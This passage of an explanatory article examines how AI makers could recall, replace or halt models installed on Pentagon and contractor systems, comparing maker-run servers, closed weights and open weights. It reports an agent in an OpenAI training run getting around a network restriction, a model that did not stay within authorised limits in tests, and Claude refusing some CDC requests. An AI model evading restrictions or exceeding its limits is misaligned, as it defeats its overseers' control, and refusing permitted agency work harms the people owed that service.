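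If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in Claude, it could not send a small patch to installed copies, because each update is a complete new model. It would have to warn the Pentagon and its contractors and deliver a replacement for them to install. Anthropic would know whom to contact, whereas Meta often would not. But it would still depend on the agency or contractor to find and delete every copy and backup, and it could not confirm the deletions itself.

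A maker with a contract also has a reason to help the agency using its model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that a commercial version of Claude was refusing some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Meta does not owe similar help to an agency that downloaded Llama.

But a maker cannot insist on taking its model off military networks at once if the government wants to keep using it. On 24 February, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Trump later threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

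Little is public about how OpenAI's and Google's classified agreements handle these matters. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) draws on contract papers obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the order against Anthropic. One section of the agreement, headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", might cover updates, but the Pentagon blacked out all of its text. In an earlier version, which both sides now call a draft, the same section described models with "minimal refusal rates".

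Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's Pentagon agreement reflected its bans on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The Intercept concluded that the terms allow any use the government considers legal. Neither account mentions who may update the models or shut them off. Breaking Defense's report on the May agreements doesn't mention such terms for Google either.

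### Halts on a maker's own servers

A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop it without anyone's help. OpenAI did this several times in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In September, after an agent in a training run got around a network restriction, the company said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

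These halts show how quickly a maker can act before a model has outside users. OpenAI had no GPT-6.1 Astra customers to warn or copies to trace, and no targeting system depended on the model. OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 is closer to a recall, since people were already using the faulty version, but OpenAI had a working predecessor to replace it.

To withdraw a faulty model, its maker also has to notice the fault and be willing to lose revenue. When the Pentagon installs closed weights on its own systems, it avoids much of the risk that the maker will cut off troops who need the model, but the maker can no longer stop every copy at once.

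| | Maker's own servers | Closed weights on government systems | Open weights with many holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows of the copies | The maker knows all of them | The maker knows whom it supplied, and the agency or contractor knows where it installed the model | Each holder knows its own copies if it kept records, and nobody knows them all |
| Who can stop them | The maker | The agency or contractor that runs the system | Each holder, for its own copies only |
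| How fast | As soon as the maker decides to act | Possibly days to block use, but about seven months to replace Claude | Similar for copies that holders know about, with no limit for the rest |

The columns describe where a copy runs, so one model can belong in more than one. Llama on Amazon's shared installation is closest to the first column, though Amazon runs it instead of the maker. Lockheed Martin's own copy of Llama belongs in the third.
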